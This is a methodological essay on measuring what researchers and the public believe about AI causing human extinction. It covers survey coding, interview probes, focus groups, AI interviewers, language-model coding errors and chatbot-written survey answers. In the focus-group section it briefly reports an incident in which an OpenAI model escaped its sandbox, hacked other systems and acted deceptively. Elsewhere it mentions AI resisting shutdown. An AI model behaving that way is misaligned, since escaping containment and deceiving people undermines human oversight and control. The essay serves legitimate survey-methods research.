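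Some of the boundaries between codes are hard to apply. The codebook defines "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use and gives the example of a powerful tool that "can be misused in the wrong hands". But "wrong hands" suggests criminals, and harm by criminals belongs under "malicious use". Another coder could reasonably have moved this answer, and perhaps many like it, from "misuse", the second most common code, to "malicious use", the most common.

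The question asked for one thing, but the published shares add up to about 137%, or an average of 1.4 codes per answer. Pew asked for one main reason, and its written answers also averaged about 1.4 codes each. Some people gave more than one worry, and some gave a single worry that fitted two codes. The share for existential risk includes everyone whose answer received that code, even if it also received another.

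### The 3% and the codes next to it

The exact share for existential risk is 3.4%, or about 126 people. It ranks sixteenth among the codes, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). O'Donovan and colleagues present this result as a corrective to the attention existential risk receives in the media and policy.

Three other codes cover worries that many people would associate with existential risk. The table adds them one at a time. "AGI" in one of the examples stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.

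| Code | Example answer | Share | Running total, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Alignment and control | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it is aligned with our interests | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Advanced AI | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Disempowerment | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable | 1.0% | 10.4% |

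The totals are maximums because an answer with two of these codes counts twice. If every answer under the three smaller codes had also received the alignment code, the merged share would be only 4.0%. A better estimate comes from four other codes that O'Donovan and colleagues merged. They report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, while the separate shares add up to 26.8%. Removing the double counting therefore reduced the total by about a fifteenth. A similar reduction would bring 10.4% down to about 9.7%. The overlap could be larger for the alignment code and the three smaller ones, since a person who writes about a rogue AI causing extinction is describing both a failure of control and its result.

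There are good reasons to merge the alignment and existential risk categories. A researcher who worries about alignment may be naming the cause of a catastrophe and omitting the outcome because it seems obvious. The codebook defines existential risk as a fear that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic or irreversible harm", and a permanent loss of human power would surely be irreversible. Karanam says that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of future AI.

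Comparing the 25% for harmful or careless use with the 3% for existential risk is also inconsistent, because the first figure merges four codes and the second is a single code. Merging four codes on each side gives about 25% and 10%. The largest single codes on each side are malicious use, at 10.6%, and alignment, at 4.0%.

The case against merging these codes is that some of the researchers counted under them were probably not thinking about extinction. The example for alignment and control could be about an unreliable system that approves loans or recommends treatment. The disempowerment code covers loss of "agency or meaning due to automation", which would include someone who expects to feel useless after losing a job. The example for advanced AI doesn't express a worry. A merged figure of 10% would be the share of researchers who wrote about powerful AI and control over it.

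The existential risk code is broader than extinction, because it also covers catastrophes that leave most people alive. The 3.4% may therefore overstate the share of answers about extinction, but it may also miss answers that mention only alignment or deadly misuse of AI by humans. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus, for example, would probably fall under malicious use. Karanam found that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case, so the answers rarely show whether they had fraud or a pandemic in mind.

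Merging codes can raise the ranking of almost any theme. Existential risk and alignment together would come fourth or fifth, close to jobs, and all four codes in the table would come second or third. But four codes about money and power (power concentration, inequality, profit-driven development and technology companies) total up to 13.0%, and merging them would put them ahead again. Under any reasonable grouping, most researchers wrote about something other than AI getting out of control. That theme totals at most 12%, even with the separate code for unspecified fears about safety (1.6%).

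Pew made the opposite choice by combining "AI taking over" and "no control over AI" into one theme. Pew's 17% is nearly six times UCL's 3%, but most of that gap comes from how the surveys grouped answers and which respondents they used as the base for the percentages. As a share of everyone surveyed, the merged theme is about 10% for Pew's American adults and at most 9% for UCL's researchers. Pew's figure includes answers about slow regulation, which has its own code in the UCL survey, but leaves out anyone who rated the risks as medium and might still have named takeover. The two groups could differ somewhat in either direction, but these results give no reason to think they differ by a factor of six.

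### What a worry question can say about belief in extinction

Asking for "one thing" forces respondents to choose among their worries even more than asking for three causes does. The title of Karanam's article is a question about whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat, followed by "Our survey suggests not". The result supports a narrower claim, that few of them named it as their greatest worry in 2024.

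In the same survey, only 1.1% of answers mentioned training data, the text and images that companies use to build AI models. Yet when O'Donovan and colleagues asked about training data directly, more than 65% of researchers wanted some limit on what companies could use, such as a requirement to get permission from the creators. Almost all of those researchers had a view on training data but named a different worry. People might likewise believe that AI could cause human extinction without mentioning it, though the survey can't show how often this happens.

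The worries researchers named also varied with their expectations about AI. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable and about a quarter disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 5% of those who agreed worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. (These figures probably describe each code separately. If they covered both codes together, researchers with no view on AGI would have had to name them more than three times as often as those who agreed to bring the overall share to around 7%.) People who doubt that AGI will arrive have little reason to fear what it might do. Of those who disagreed, 10% named hype as a worry, compared with 2% of those who agreed.

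The 2024 shares are therefore a poor guide to what researchers would write now. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and more researchers may expect AGI. That alone would raise the share naming existential risk only a little, since only about 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable named it. A larger rise would require researchers who expect AGI to become more worried about extinction relative to other concerns.

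Asking about extinction directly gives a very different impression. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Katja Grace, who led the survey, reports that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. At least half of them therefore considered such an outcome a real possibility, while only about 3% of the researchers in UCL's survey named existential risk as a main worry. These results can be consistent, because someone who puts extinction at 5% and widespread job losses at 80% might well write about jobs.

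The two teams disagree about which kind of question is better. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and conceals how uncertain and varied their views are. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that they at least refute the idea that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which Grace takes as evidence that the result did not come from people strongly committed to worrying about AI. These researchers' answers also suggest that many people gave a number for something they had barely considered, which is the problem Barten sees in asking the public for probabilities.

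Grace also criticises UCL's sample. AI Impacts paid its participants and heard from 15% of those it contacted. It puts UCL's response rate at 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose responses the UCL team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. With a response rate this low, the 3.4% could be wrong by much more than its sampling error of about 0.6 points if researchers who worry about extinction were unusually likely or unlikely to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions may not be typical of the field. A better sample would make their figure more accurate, but it would still cover only respondents' greatest worry.

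A general question about worries therefore gives roughly a minimum for how many people believe AI could cause human extinction. Those who wrote about extinction evidently took it seriously, but people who wrote about jobs or misinformation might consider it likely, unlikely or impossible. The answers provide even less information about how people think extinction would happen. UCL's example of an existential risk answer, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", includes the agent and the outcome but not the means. Asking everyone at the end of the survey whether and how AI could cause human extinction would have shown what the roughly 3,600 researchers who named other worries believed about it.

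## Interviews that ask how it would happen

People who type their answers into a text box can't be asked follow-up questions, so the researcher who wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" in UCL's survey had no further chance to explain how anyone would die. An interviewer can ask a follow-up question, called a probe, such as "how would that happen?" and keep asking until the person gives a means or says they don't have one in mind.

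Some probes give away more than others. The table follows an invented man whose first answer is "robots take over".

| Type of question | Interviewer's question | His answer | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | What effect could AI have on humanity? | "Robots take over." | He volunteers no mechanism |
| Neutral probe | Can you tell me more about that? | "They'd run everything and we'd have no say." | He fears losing control, but still gives no mechanism |
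| Mechanism probe | What would happen to people then? | "I suppose nobody would grow food for us." | He has a mechanism, perhaps a new one |
| Suggestion | Could AI start a nuclear war? | "Oh yes, that too." | Very little |

He volunteered neither starvation nor nuclear war as a mechanism, and it was the interviewer who brought up nuclear war. A coder who read only the full transcript might still credit him with both. To avoid this, researchers can record which question came before each statement and report how many people gave a mechanism at each stage.

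*Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) recommends an order that keeps these stages apart. The interviewer opens with a general question, encourages the person to say more until they have nothing to add, and only then asks about specifics, because a specific question asked too early can teach people the answer. In a study of smart electricity meters, interviewers began by asking only what people had heard about the meters. People wrongly expected the meters to show how much each appliance used and to suggest ways of saving. If the interviewers had first explained what the meters were for, they would have corrected this mistake before they could record it.

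Interviewers also have to wait while people search for words, without finishing their sentences for them. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom have found that it is especially hard for experts in the subject not to start teaching. An AI safety researcher who hears "robots take over" could easily reply "so we'd lose control of them?" and get a yes.

### Mapping beliefs onto an expert diagram

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the mental-models method about three decades ago. It uses this kind of interview as one step in a larger study. A mental model is a person's own idea of how something works. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Mental Models Interviews*, start by drawing the experts' understanding of a risk as an influence diagram.

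Each factor in the diagram is a node, and arrows connect the nodes. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, 2023), an arrow means that knowing one factor should influence predictions of another. For a pandemic that someone created with AI, the nodes might include who can use the AI system, whether it can design a dangerous virus, whether a laboratory would make the virus, and how soon a vaccine would arrive. The researchers draw most of the diagram before they write the interview questions, because it determines which topics the interview has to cover.

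They then interview members of the public while "imposing as little as possible of other people's ideas". The interviewer therefore doesn't show anyone the diagram and uses it only towards the end, to ask about topics the person hasn't raised.

Next, two coders independently match what each person said to the nodes. In the pandemic example, "terrorists get hold of it" would go under the node for who can use the system, and "there'd be no vaccine" under the node for the vaccine. Nodes with nothing under them show which steps the person left out. Statements that don't fit any node get new codes, which can be the most useful. For example, interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, showed that people thought of it as long-lasting contamination, like toxic waste, though it is easy to deal with.

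Finally, the researchers turn the beliefs they found into a closed questionnaire and give it to a larger sample to estimate how common each belief is.

The method is harder to apply to AI. Climate scientists could say with confidence which of the causes people named were wrong. Experts have no comparable agreement on how AI would cause human extinction, or whether it would. A diagram could show the routes they have proposed, but a coder couldn't use it to mark a respondent's route as a misconception.

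### What people said about climate change before and after seeing a list

In the first part of *What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, Bostrom, Morgan and colleagues (1994) used interviews to find out how the public understood the subject. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recall the opening prompt as "tell us about climate change".

People tended to confuse global warming with the loss of the ozone layer, and weather with climate. They often blamed cars, industry, aerosol cans and pollution in general. Some took "greenhouse effect" literally and expected a hot, steamy climate. A closed question about carbon dioxide would have missed most of this, because the researchers could only have listed confusions they already knew about.

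*Got gas?*, a later comparison by some of the same researchers (Bostrom, Crosman and colleagues), gives figures for 37 interviews held in Pittsburgh in 1992. In their first, open-ended responses, 85% of the interviewees named air pollution as a cause of climate change and 19% named carbon dioxide. About half proposed controlling air pollution to address it. People's ideas about the cause seem to have influenced which solutions they favoured, although the comparison shows this only for the group. The same could apply to AI, since someone who expects terrorists to misuse it may want different safeguards from someone who expects it to act by itself.

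In the second part of the study, Read, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) built a questionnaire from the interviews and gave it to two convenience samples of well-educated people. Respondents had a poor grasp of the main points, which are that global warming would result mostly from carbon dioxide and that most of the additional carbon dioxide comes from burning fossil fuels. They too confused the problem with ozone loss, and they struggled to distinguish measures against climate change from general good environmental practice.

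The questionnaire also shows that, in the last step of the method, people may agree with options just because they are listed. In *What's in a name?*, Whitmarsh (2009) reports that only 18% of Read and colleagues' respondents named burning fossil fuels as a cause unprompted, but most accepted a list of possible effects, from rising sea levels to oxygen shortages and war. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is about causes and the second about effects. Still, few people would have thought of oxygen shortages unprompted. Whitmarsh attributes such results to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey presents. A closed questionnaire about AI would have the same weakness, even if every option came from an interview.

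The wording of even a very open question can suggest answers. Whitmarsh sent questionnaires to households in the south of England and got 589 back. About half asked what people knew about "climate change" and the rest what they knew about "global warming". Rising temperatures came up in 30% of the answers about global warming and about 16% of the answers about climate change (calculated from the published totals). The word "warming" apparently nearly doubled the share. An interviewer who opens with "AI takeover" should likewise expect to hear more about rebellious machines than one who opens with "AI disasters".

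### What a small sample can find

Interviews take a long time to conduct and code, so researchers usually stop when further interviews reveal no new beliefs. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say that 10 to 15 interviews are often enough to reveal the most common beliefs. Simple probability supports this. If a share p of the public holds a belief, and everyone who holds it mentions it, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen interviewees mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

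| Share of the public holding the belief | Chance of hearing it in 15 interviews | Chance of hearing it in 37 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 79% | 98% |
| 5% | 54% | 85% |
| 2% | 26% | 53% |

Fifteen interviews would therefore probably reveal any mechanism that a fifth of the public had in mind, but would miss most of those that only one person in fifty had. If the aim is to list every pathway people imagine, recruiting people from very different backgrounds improves the chance of finding the rare ones.

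The same 15 interviews can't show how common a mechanism is. If five of the 15 people described an engineered virus, the estimate would be 33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 58%. That interval assumes the people were chosen at random, but interviewers usually recruit for variety or convenience.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. *Got gas?* also covers 56 interviews held in Seattle in 2008, in which 35% named carbon dioxide, compared with 19% in Pittsburgh. With so few people, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The share proposing pollution control fell from 51% to 9%, which is far too much to be chance, but the change of city may have contributed. Repeating the questionnaire is a better way to measure trends. Reynolds, Bostrom and colleagues (2010) did this in *Now What Do People Know About Global Climate Change?*, which compares the 1992 survey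 with answers that similarly well-educated people gave to the same questions in 2009.

### Focus groups before and after a real incident

In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious held focus groups on AI risk with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial to show how they reacted to a message as they heard it. Engagious wanted to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules, so *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers reactions to a script rather than what people believed beforehand. It does not give the number of participants or any codes or counts.

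In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

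The incident probably made catastrophe more believable, but the comparison can't show by how much, because Engagious had also rewritten other parts of the script. People can also find catastrophe plausible without having a mechanism in mind. In the incident, an AI system got out and attacked computers, and a listener would still have to work out how that could lead to people dying.

After hearing the second script, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious acknowledges that this was likely because the script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood. Pew's respondents also mentioned *Terminator* and *2001*, although Pew's published questions did not mention films. Their answers are therefore better evidence that people connect AI with these stories unprompted.

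The script also supplied three pathways: people causing catastrophic harm with AI, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself. A participant who then talked about any of these may just have been repeating the script.

Another drawback of focus groups is that people tend to hold back beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom therefore advise against using focus groups to study individuals' understanding. Someone with an unusual idea about how AI could kill people might say nothing. Several others might agree with the first person to mention *Terminator*, so their answers wouldn't be independent.

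A specific example doesn't always make people more worried. In *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), Slingshot Strategies describes a "focus poll", which is meant to combine the depth of a focus group with the scale of a national poll. Respondents were sceptical when asked about AI in war in general. A further question, quoted in the firm's *Focus Poll* results (2026), included the US military's statement that it had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, at a speed impossible without it. In response to that question, more people expressed support than any other view. The example came with the military's account of its benefits, just as Engagious's example came with a warning. In both studies, views shifted in the direction the example favoured, so the later answers don't reliably show what people thought before.

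### YouGov's AI interviewer

Interview samples are small mainly because human interviewers are expensive, but software can hold hundreds of conversations at once. Between 15 and 30 April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to question 1,263 adults in the United Kingdom. The interviewer asked them to imagine speaking to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, then asked, "What would you want to say to them about AI?" The prompt suggested thinking about their feelings, experiences, hopes and concerns, but mentioned no particular danger.

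After that, the AI interviewer chose its follow-up questions based on what the person had said, up to a limit of 12 questions. Software analysed the interviews and wrote descriptions of 14 topics, and human analysts then commented on the results. One topic, "safety and catastrophic risk", came up in 26% of interviews.

YouGov's analysts overstate this result when they describe it as more than a quarter of interviewees fearing a catastrophic ending. The topic also includes loss of human control, weaponisation, military use and any other serious or large-scale harm. A person who objected to autonomous drones would fit the topic's description without having thought about extinction. YouGov doesn't publish a separate share for existential risk, and how accurately the software sorted the answers is also uncertain.

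The 26% is also not comparable with Pew's 17% for human control of AI, which comes from a single question to Americans who rated the risks as high. In a conversation of up to 12 questions, people have time to raise more subjects, so almost any topic would come up more often. YouGov gives shares for 12 of its 14 topics, and these alone average about 3.0 topics per interview, compared with about 1.4 codes per answer in Pew's survey.

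YouGov counted 1,964 mentions of catastrophic risk, or about six for each interview in which it came up. Its analysts conclude that the people who raised it spent half or more of their interviews on the subject. But a single answer may contain several mentions, and the interviewing software based its follow-up questions on what people had already said. If someone mentioned losing control once and the software asked about it three more times, the later mentions would be partly due to those questions.

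The answer that YouGov quotes for this topic compares badly managed AI to a tsunami and calls it "potentially apocalyptic". It conveys the scale of the danger but gives no mechanism. In an answer quoted under ethics, a man from the North West of England said that AI was already helping governments to wage war cheaply and foresaw "greed, war, market corruption and collapse in society". This comes closer to a mechanism, because war would kill people, but he expected everything to end in "chaos", which might leave most people alive.

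YouGov doesn't say which follow-up questions came before these answers, so readers can't tell what people volunteered from what they said only after a probe. YouGov says it can trace quotes back to the original transcripts, so it could count how many people raised catastrophe in reply to the opening prompt, how many only later, and how often the interviewer had mentioned it first.

With more than 1,200 interviews, sampling error is small, but YouGov warns that the sample isn't representative because people chose to talk to an AI interviewer. Those who most dislike or distrust AI may well have refused, and they might be more likely than others to fear a catastrophe. A large sample of volunteers is better than 15 interviews for finding rare ideas, but its percentages don't describe the public.

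### Do probes find mechanisms or create them?

Neither YouGov nor Engagious reports asking people how AI would kill anyone. Suppose a researcher interviewed 100 people and did ask, with these invented results:

| When the person first gave a mechanism | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| In the first answer | 12 | 12 |
| After "can you tell me more about that?" | 21 | 33 |
| After "how would that kill people?" | 40 | 73 |
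| Never | 27 | |

The researcher could report that 12%, 33% or 73% of these people had a mechanism in mind. A critic would object to the 73% because the question "how would that kill people?" implies there is an answer, and most people would rather give one, perhaps drawn from a film, than admit they have no idea. People also often overrate how well they can explain things, and someone who puts together an explanation in ten seconds may have forgotten it by the next day.

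A defender of probing would object to the 12%, because "AI will wipe us out" may feel like a complete answer to someone who has pictured the whole sequence. Someone who has read a book about engineered viruses might give the same first answer as someone who has never thought about the subject, and only a probe would tell them apart.

Each objection is correct about one figure. The first answers give a minimum, and the total after all the probes is probably closer to a maximum. The 33% seems the best single estimate, because "can you tell me more about that?" lets people continue without implying that they should have a mechanism in mind. But researchers should publish all three figures, since the differences between them show how much the result depends on the questioning.

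The objection to probing is weaker when the aim is to collect the range of pathways people can imagine. A mechanism that someone invents during an interview still shows which explanations come easily to them, and they might well give the same one to a friend who asked. But a researcher who presents it as a belief the person already held is misleading readers.

Interviewers can make people less likely to invent an answer by making it easy to say they don't have one, for example by asking "do you have a picture of how that would happen, or is it not something you've thought about?" They can also begin with a question that most people find easy. In *Investing in a good pair of wellies*, a British study of how non-experts understand the language of climate change, interviewers asked people which three impacts worried them most, then asked more about those. A researcher could similarly start with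 the Existential Risk Observatory's cause question, then ask how each of the three events would end humanity. People would then have to explain asteroids and pandemics as well as AI. If they had as much trouble explaining how a pandemic could kill everyone, their vague answers about AI would be little evidence that AI is especially hard to explain.

The researcher could interview the 40 people again a month later to find out how many had made up their mechanism when asked. If there were five equally popular mechanisms and everyone picked one at random each time, about eight people would give the same one twice. If 30 did, most of them would seem to have a settled idea, though some might only be remembering their first answer. A result close to eight would be easier to interpret, because people who already had a mechanism in mind would be unlikely to change it so often.

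## Language models as coders and as respondents

Interviews and large surveys produce more text than most research teams have time to read, so many teams now use a language model to code it. Elsey and Moss used GPT-4o-mini this way in their British survey. Some respondents also use a language model to write their answers. Either practice can change the published percentages even if people's beliefs stay the same.

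### How a model applies a codebook

To code answers with a language model, researchers write a prompt, an instruction containing the survey question, the codes with their definitions, the answer, and often some coded examples. The model returns a code. Von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?*, did this with German answers to a question about why people take part in a survey panel. They told the model to assign each answer to exactly one of 22 categories. They sent each answer separately so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones, and shuffled the categories each time in case their order mattered.

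Their prompt also included the instruction "Make your best guess, even if it is hard." Dewitt and colleagues instead advise human coders to leave doubtful answers unclassified. In a survey about how AI could kill everyone, a model told to guess might put "it'll be the end of us" under armed robots, even though the respondent mentioned no robots.

To find out how accurate the model is, researchers code some of the answers by hand and compare. The simplest measure is the share of answers that get the same code. A stricter one, the F1 score, is calculated separately for each code:

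F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the answers the model assigned to a code that belong there, and recall is the share of the answers belonging there that the model found. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score for each code and report the average across codes, called macro F1, in which a code with ten answers counts as much as one with a thousand.

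### How closely models match human coders

An early test used answers to the British Election Study's question about the most important issue facing the country. Mellon, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Do AIs know what the most important issue is?*, found that the best model, Anthropic's Claude-1.3, chose the same one of 50 categories as the original human coder 93.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for a second human coder. But many of the answers were identical and easy to code. When the researchers counted each distinct answer only once, agreement fell to 81.0% for the model and 86.6% for the second coder. The cause question also gets many identical answers, such as "nuclear war", so a model could score well overall and still do badly on the unusual answers that describe how AI would kill people.

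Von der Heyde and colleagues gave their models a harder task. Two human coders had agreed closely on the 5,072 German answers, with a kappa of 0.91. GPT-4o, given one example per category, reached a macro F1 of only 0.71. It did very well on common, obvious reasons such as the payment, and very badly on the categories for "other" and "no reason". It left uncategorized more than 60% of the answers that the human coders had put under "no reason", which included "don't know" and "???". When the researchers trained GPT-4o further on 4,048 of the coded answers, its macro F1 on the rest rose to 0.87, mostly because it got better at these categories. A model coding extinction surveys might similarly mishandle "no idea", an answer that matters a great deal when counting people who have no mechanism in mind.

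GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer results are better. In *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (2026), Hudde and Taflinger studied 1,419 answers from young Americans about whether they would date a supporter of the other political party. They devised 15 codes, coded every answer themselves, and then gave the same instructions to two master's students and to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The most advanced models matched the researchers' coding better than the students did, and improved further when given 200 coded answers as examples.

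This kind of test treats the researchers' own coding as correct, and the models may have learned the researchers' habits, including any bad ones, from the coded examples. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) tested the assumption that human coding is correct by having an expert compare human and model coding of teachers' messages without knowing which was which. The expert showed no overall preference, and sometimes preferred a model's coding even when the human coders agreed with one another. The results varied greatly by code, with models doing better on 12 codes and people on 15. A team coding answers about AI should therefore test each code it plans to report.

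Some researchers compare several models instead. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three models from different companies coded 756 answers from a student survey and gave identical codes to 58.9% of them. The researchers accepted those codes without further checks, but acknowledged that agreement between models shows only that the coding is reliable, not necessarily correct. Models trained on much of the same text could easily make the same mistake.

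Models can also draft the codes. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared the categories that GPT-5 and human coders each developed for 903 survey answers. It measured how similarly they grouped the answers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is identical grouping. Agreement was 0.68 between two human coders and 0.61 between people and the model. The small gap is encouraging, but even at 0.68, two competent people could publish different lists of worries from the same answers.

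### Why topic-modelling software is different

Topic-modelling software sorts texts into groups of similar ones without a codebook, and a researcher then decides what each group is about. Older programs group texts that share vocabulary. BERTopic, which the UCL team tried on AI researchers' worries, first converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning, so it can also group texts that say similar things in different words.

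O'Donovan and colleagues report that the trial was unhelpful but don't say why. One of their published examples suggests a possible reason. A researcher worried about people using much less intelligent AI for their own benefit, and mentioned a "super intelligent gone-rogue AI" and the fictional computers HAL 9000 and Skynet only to say that these were not the worry. The team coded the answer as malicious use, but software that groups texts by similarity could easily have put it with the answers about rogue AI. The coders also knew that complaints about "black box" models belonged with those about explainability and transparency.

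A current language model with the team's codebook would probably handle both cases correctly, because the codebook specifies which distinctions matter. But most surveys contain few answers about extinction, and even a very accurate model can badly miscount a rare code.

### How a rare code gets overcounted

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question about AI, and 50 of them write about extinction. A model finds 90% of those 50 answers. It also wrongly includes 3% of the other 950 answers, such as "AI will wipe out graphic designers".

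| | About AI extinction | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model includes the answer | 45 | 28.5 | 73.5 |
| Model leaves the answer out | 5 | 921.5 | 926.5 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model counts about 74 answers instead of 50, so the published share would be 7.4% instead of 5%. The overcount comes from the 3% error rate, which applies to 950 answers, while the 90% rate applies to only 50.

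The usual measures would hardly reveal the problem, because the model codes nearly 97% of the answers correctly and its kappa is about 0.71, just above the common threshold of 0.70. Chris Soria found a similar contrast when comparing eight models with human coders on 3,200 answers. The models agreed with the human consensus on 82% to 97% of decisions, depending on the category, but their macro F1 was lower.

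A model can also undercount. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) found that three models did not assign rare codes often enough, though some of those codes had only three to five true cases. If a model found 60% of the 50 extinction answers and wrongly included 0.5% of the others, it would count about 35. Two models could therefore produce estimates of 3.5% and 7.4% from the same answers.

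A small random check measures these errors poorly. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people respond to imagined AI policy scenarios, had two human raters check a model's coding. The model's kappa with the two raters was 0.91 and 0.80 on all 200 answers they rated, but 0.71 and 0.66 on the 100 that the researchers had picked at random. Each rater found only 9 to 13 positive cases among those 100, so the 95% interval for the 0.71 ran from 0.39 to 0.93. In the invented survey, a random 100 answers would contain even fewer positive cases, with only about five on extinction.

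Reading every answer that the model includes works better. In the invented survey, someone would read 74 answers and discard about 29, leaving 45, or 4.5%, which is much closer to the truth than 7.4%. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used this method for a rare code in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. A model flagged 73 cases as AI use that a study's instructions prohibited, and the researchers confirmed 61 by reading them. They point out that this doesn't show how many cases the model missed. Finding the five missed answers in the invented survey would be slow, since 200 answers picked at random from the 926 excluded ones would contain, on average, only about one of them.

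In repeated surveys, switching to a newer model that makes fewer mistakes can change the results even when public opinion hasn't changed. If the next model still found 90% of the extinction answers but wrongly included only 1% of the others, it would count about 55, and the published share would fall from 7.4% to 5.5%. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the old answers and recoding them with the new model.

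### How many answers a model writes

Accurate coding doesn't help if the respondent didn't write the answer. The DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built a program that could complete surveys by itself. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person. His program shows that this kind of automation is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that the debate confuses such programs with people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. One of these researchers works for Prolific, which supplied the respondents for several of the extinction surveys, and another used to advise the company.

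Programs that answer surveys by themselves still seem to be rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies were probably not from a person. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, the figure was around 16%. Westwood noted Prolific's financial interest in the result and objected that outsiders couldn't test its detection tool.

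Respondents who use a chatbot for help are more common, but estimates vary widely. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, surveyed Prolific users, and 34% said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, compared what people typed with what they submitted. In three Prolific studies from 2025 with 928 participants, about 9% apparently pasted answers from AI or another source, even though the researchers had taken steps to discourage it.

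Sehgal and colleagues have the most direct evidence of how often respondents use ChatGPT in online studies. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them with 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies. These people used ChatGPT for only 1% of the submissions, though 68% of them used it for at least one. Five percent of the people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

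These figures conflict less than they seem to. The 34% is a share of people who had ever done it, while the 1% is a share of submissions, including many to studies that presumably had no open-ended questions. About 0.6% of all submissions included free text from ChatGPT. If only one submission in ten had included a free-text question, the rate among those would be nearly 6%, not far from the 9%. Most of the 408 people also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have.

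The risk that respondents will paste in a chatbot's answer probably depends on the question. Few people would open a chatbot to list three causes of extinction. Explaining how AI could kill everyone is harder, and *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that people most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Researchers should therefore expect the most pasted answers when they ask respondents to explain how AI could cause extinction.

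### How pasted answers differ

Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared people's answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT with answers they generated using language models. The models' answers were more alike and more positive. People used more concrete and emotional language, and were ruder about groups they disliked.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for the same pattern in a real survey, which asked Americans about privacy and drones. They suspected people of using AI if they admitted it or if the way they copied and pasted suggested it. Among those who took the standard survey, they suspected 8% on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. On a question about handling personal data, the suspected answers covered a median of four themes, while the others covered one. The suspected answers were also more alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.535, compared with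 0.347 for the others, on a measure where identical texts score 1.

The platforms may explain part of this difference. Of the 46 people under suspicion, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while nearly all of those not under suspicion came from Prolific. The comparison is therefore largely between workers on two platforms, who might have written different answers even without AI. The simulations by Zhang, Xu and Alvero don't have this weakness, but they show what models produce when researchers prompt them, which may differ from what respondents submit.

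If the pattern holds for questions about AI and extinction, pasted answers would be easy to mistake for unusually thoughtful ones. A person might write "robots, I guess", while a chatbot might list engineered viruses, cyberattacks on power grids, and AI systems that resist shutdown. A coder who allows several codes per answer would credit the person who pasted the list with three ideas. A few such answers could noticeably raise the share of respondents recorded as naming any pathway that people rarely think of on their own.

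### The cause that 241 models chose

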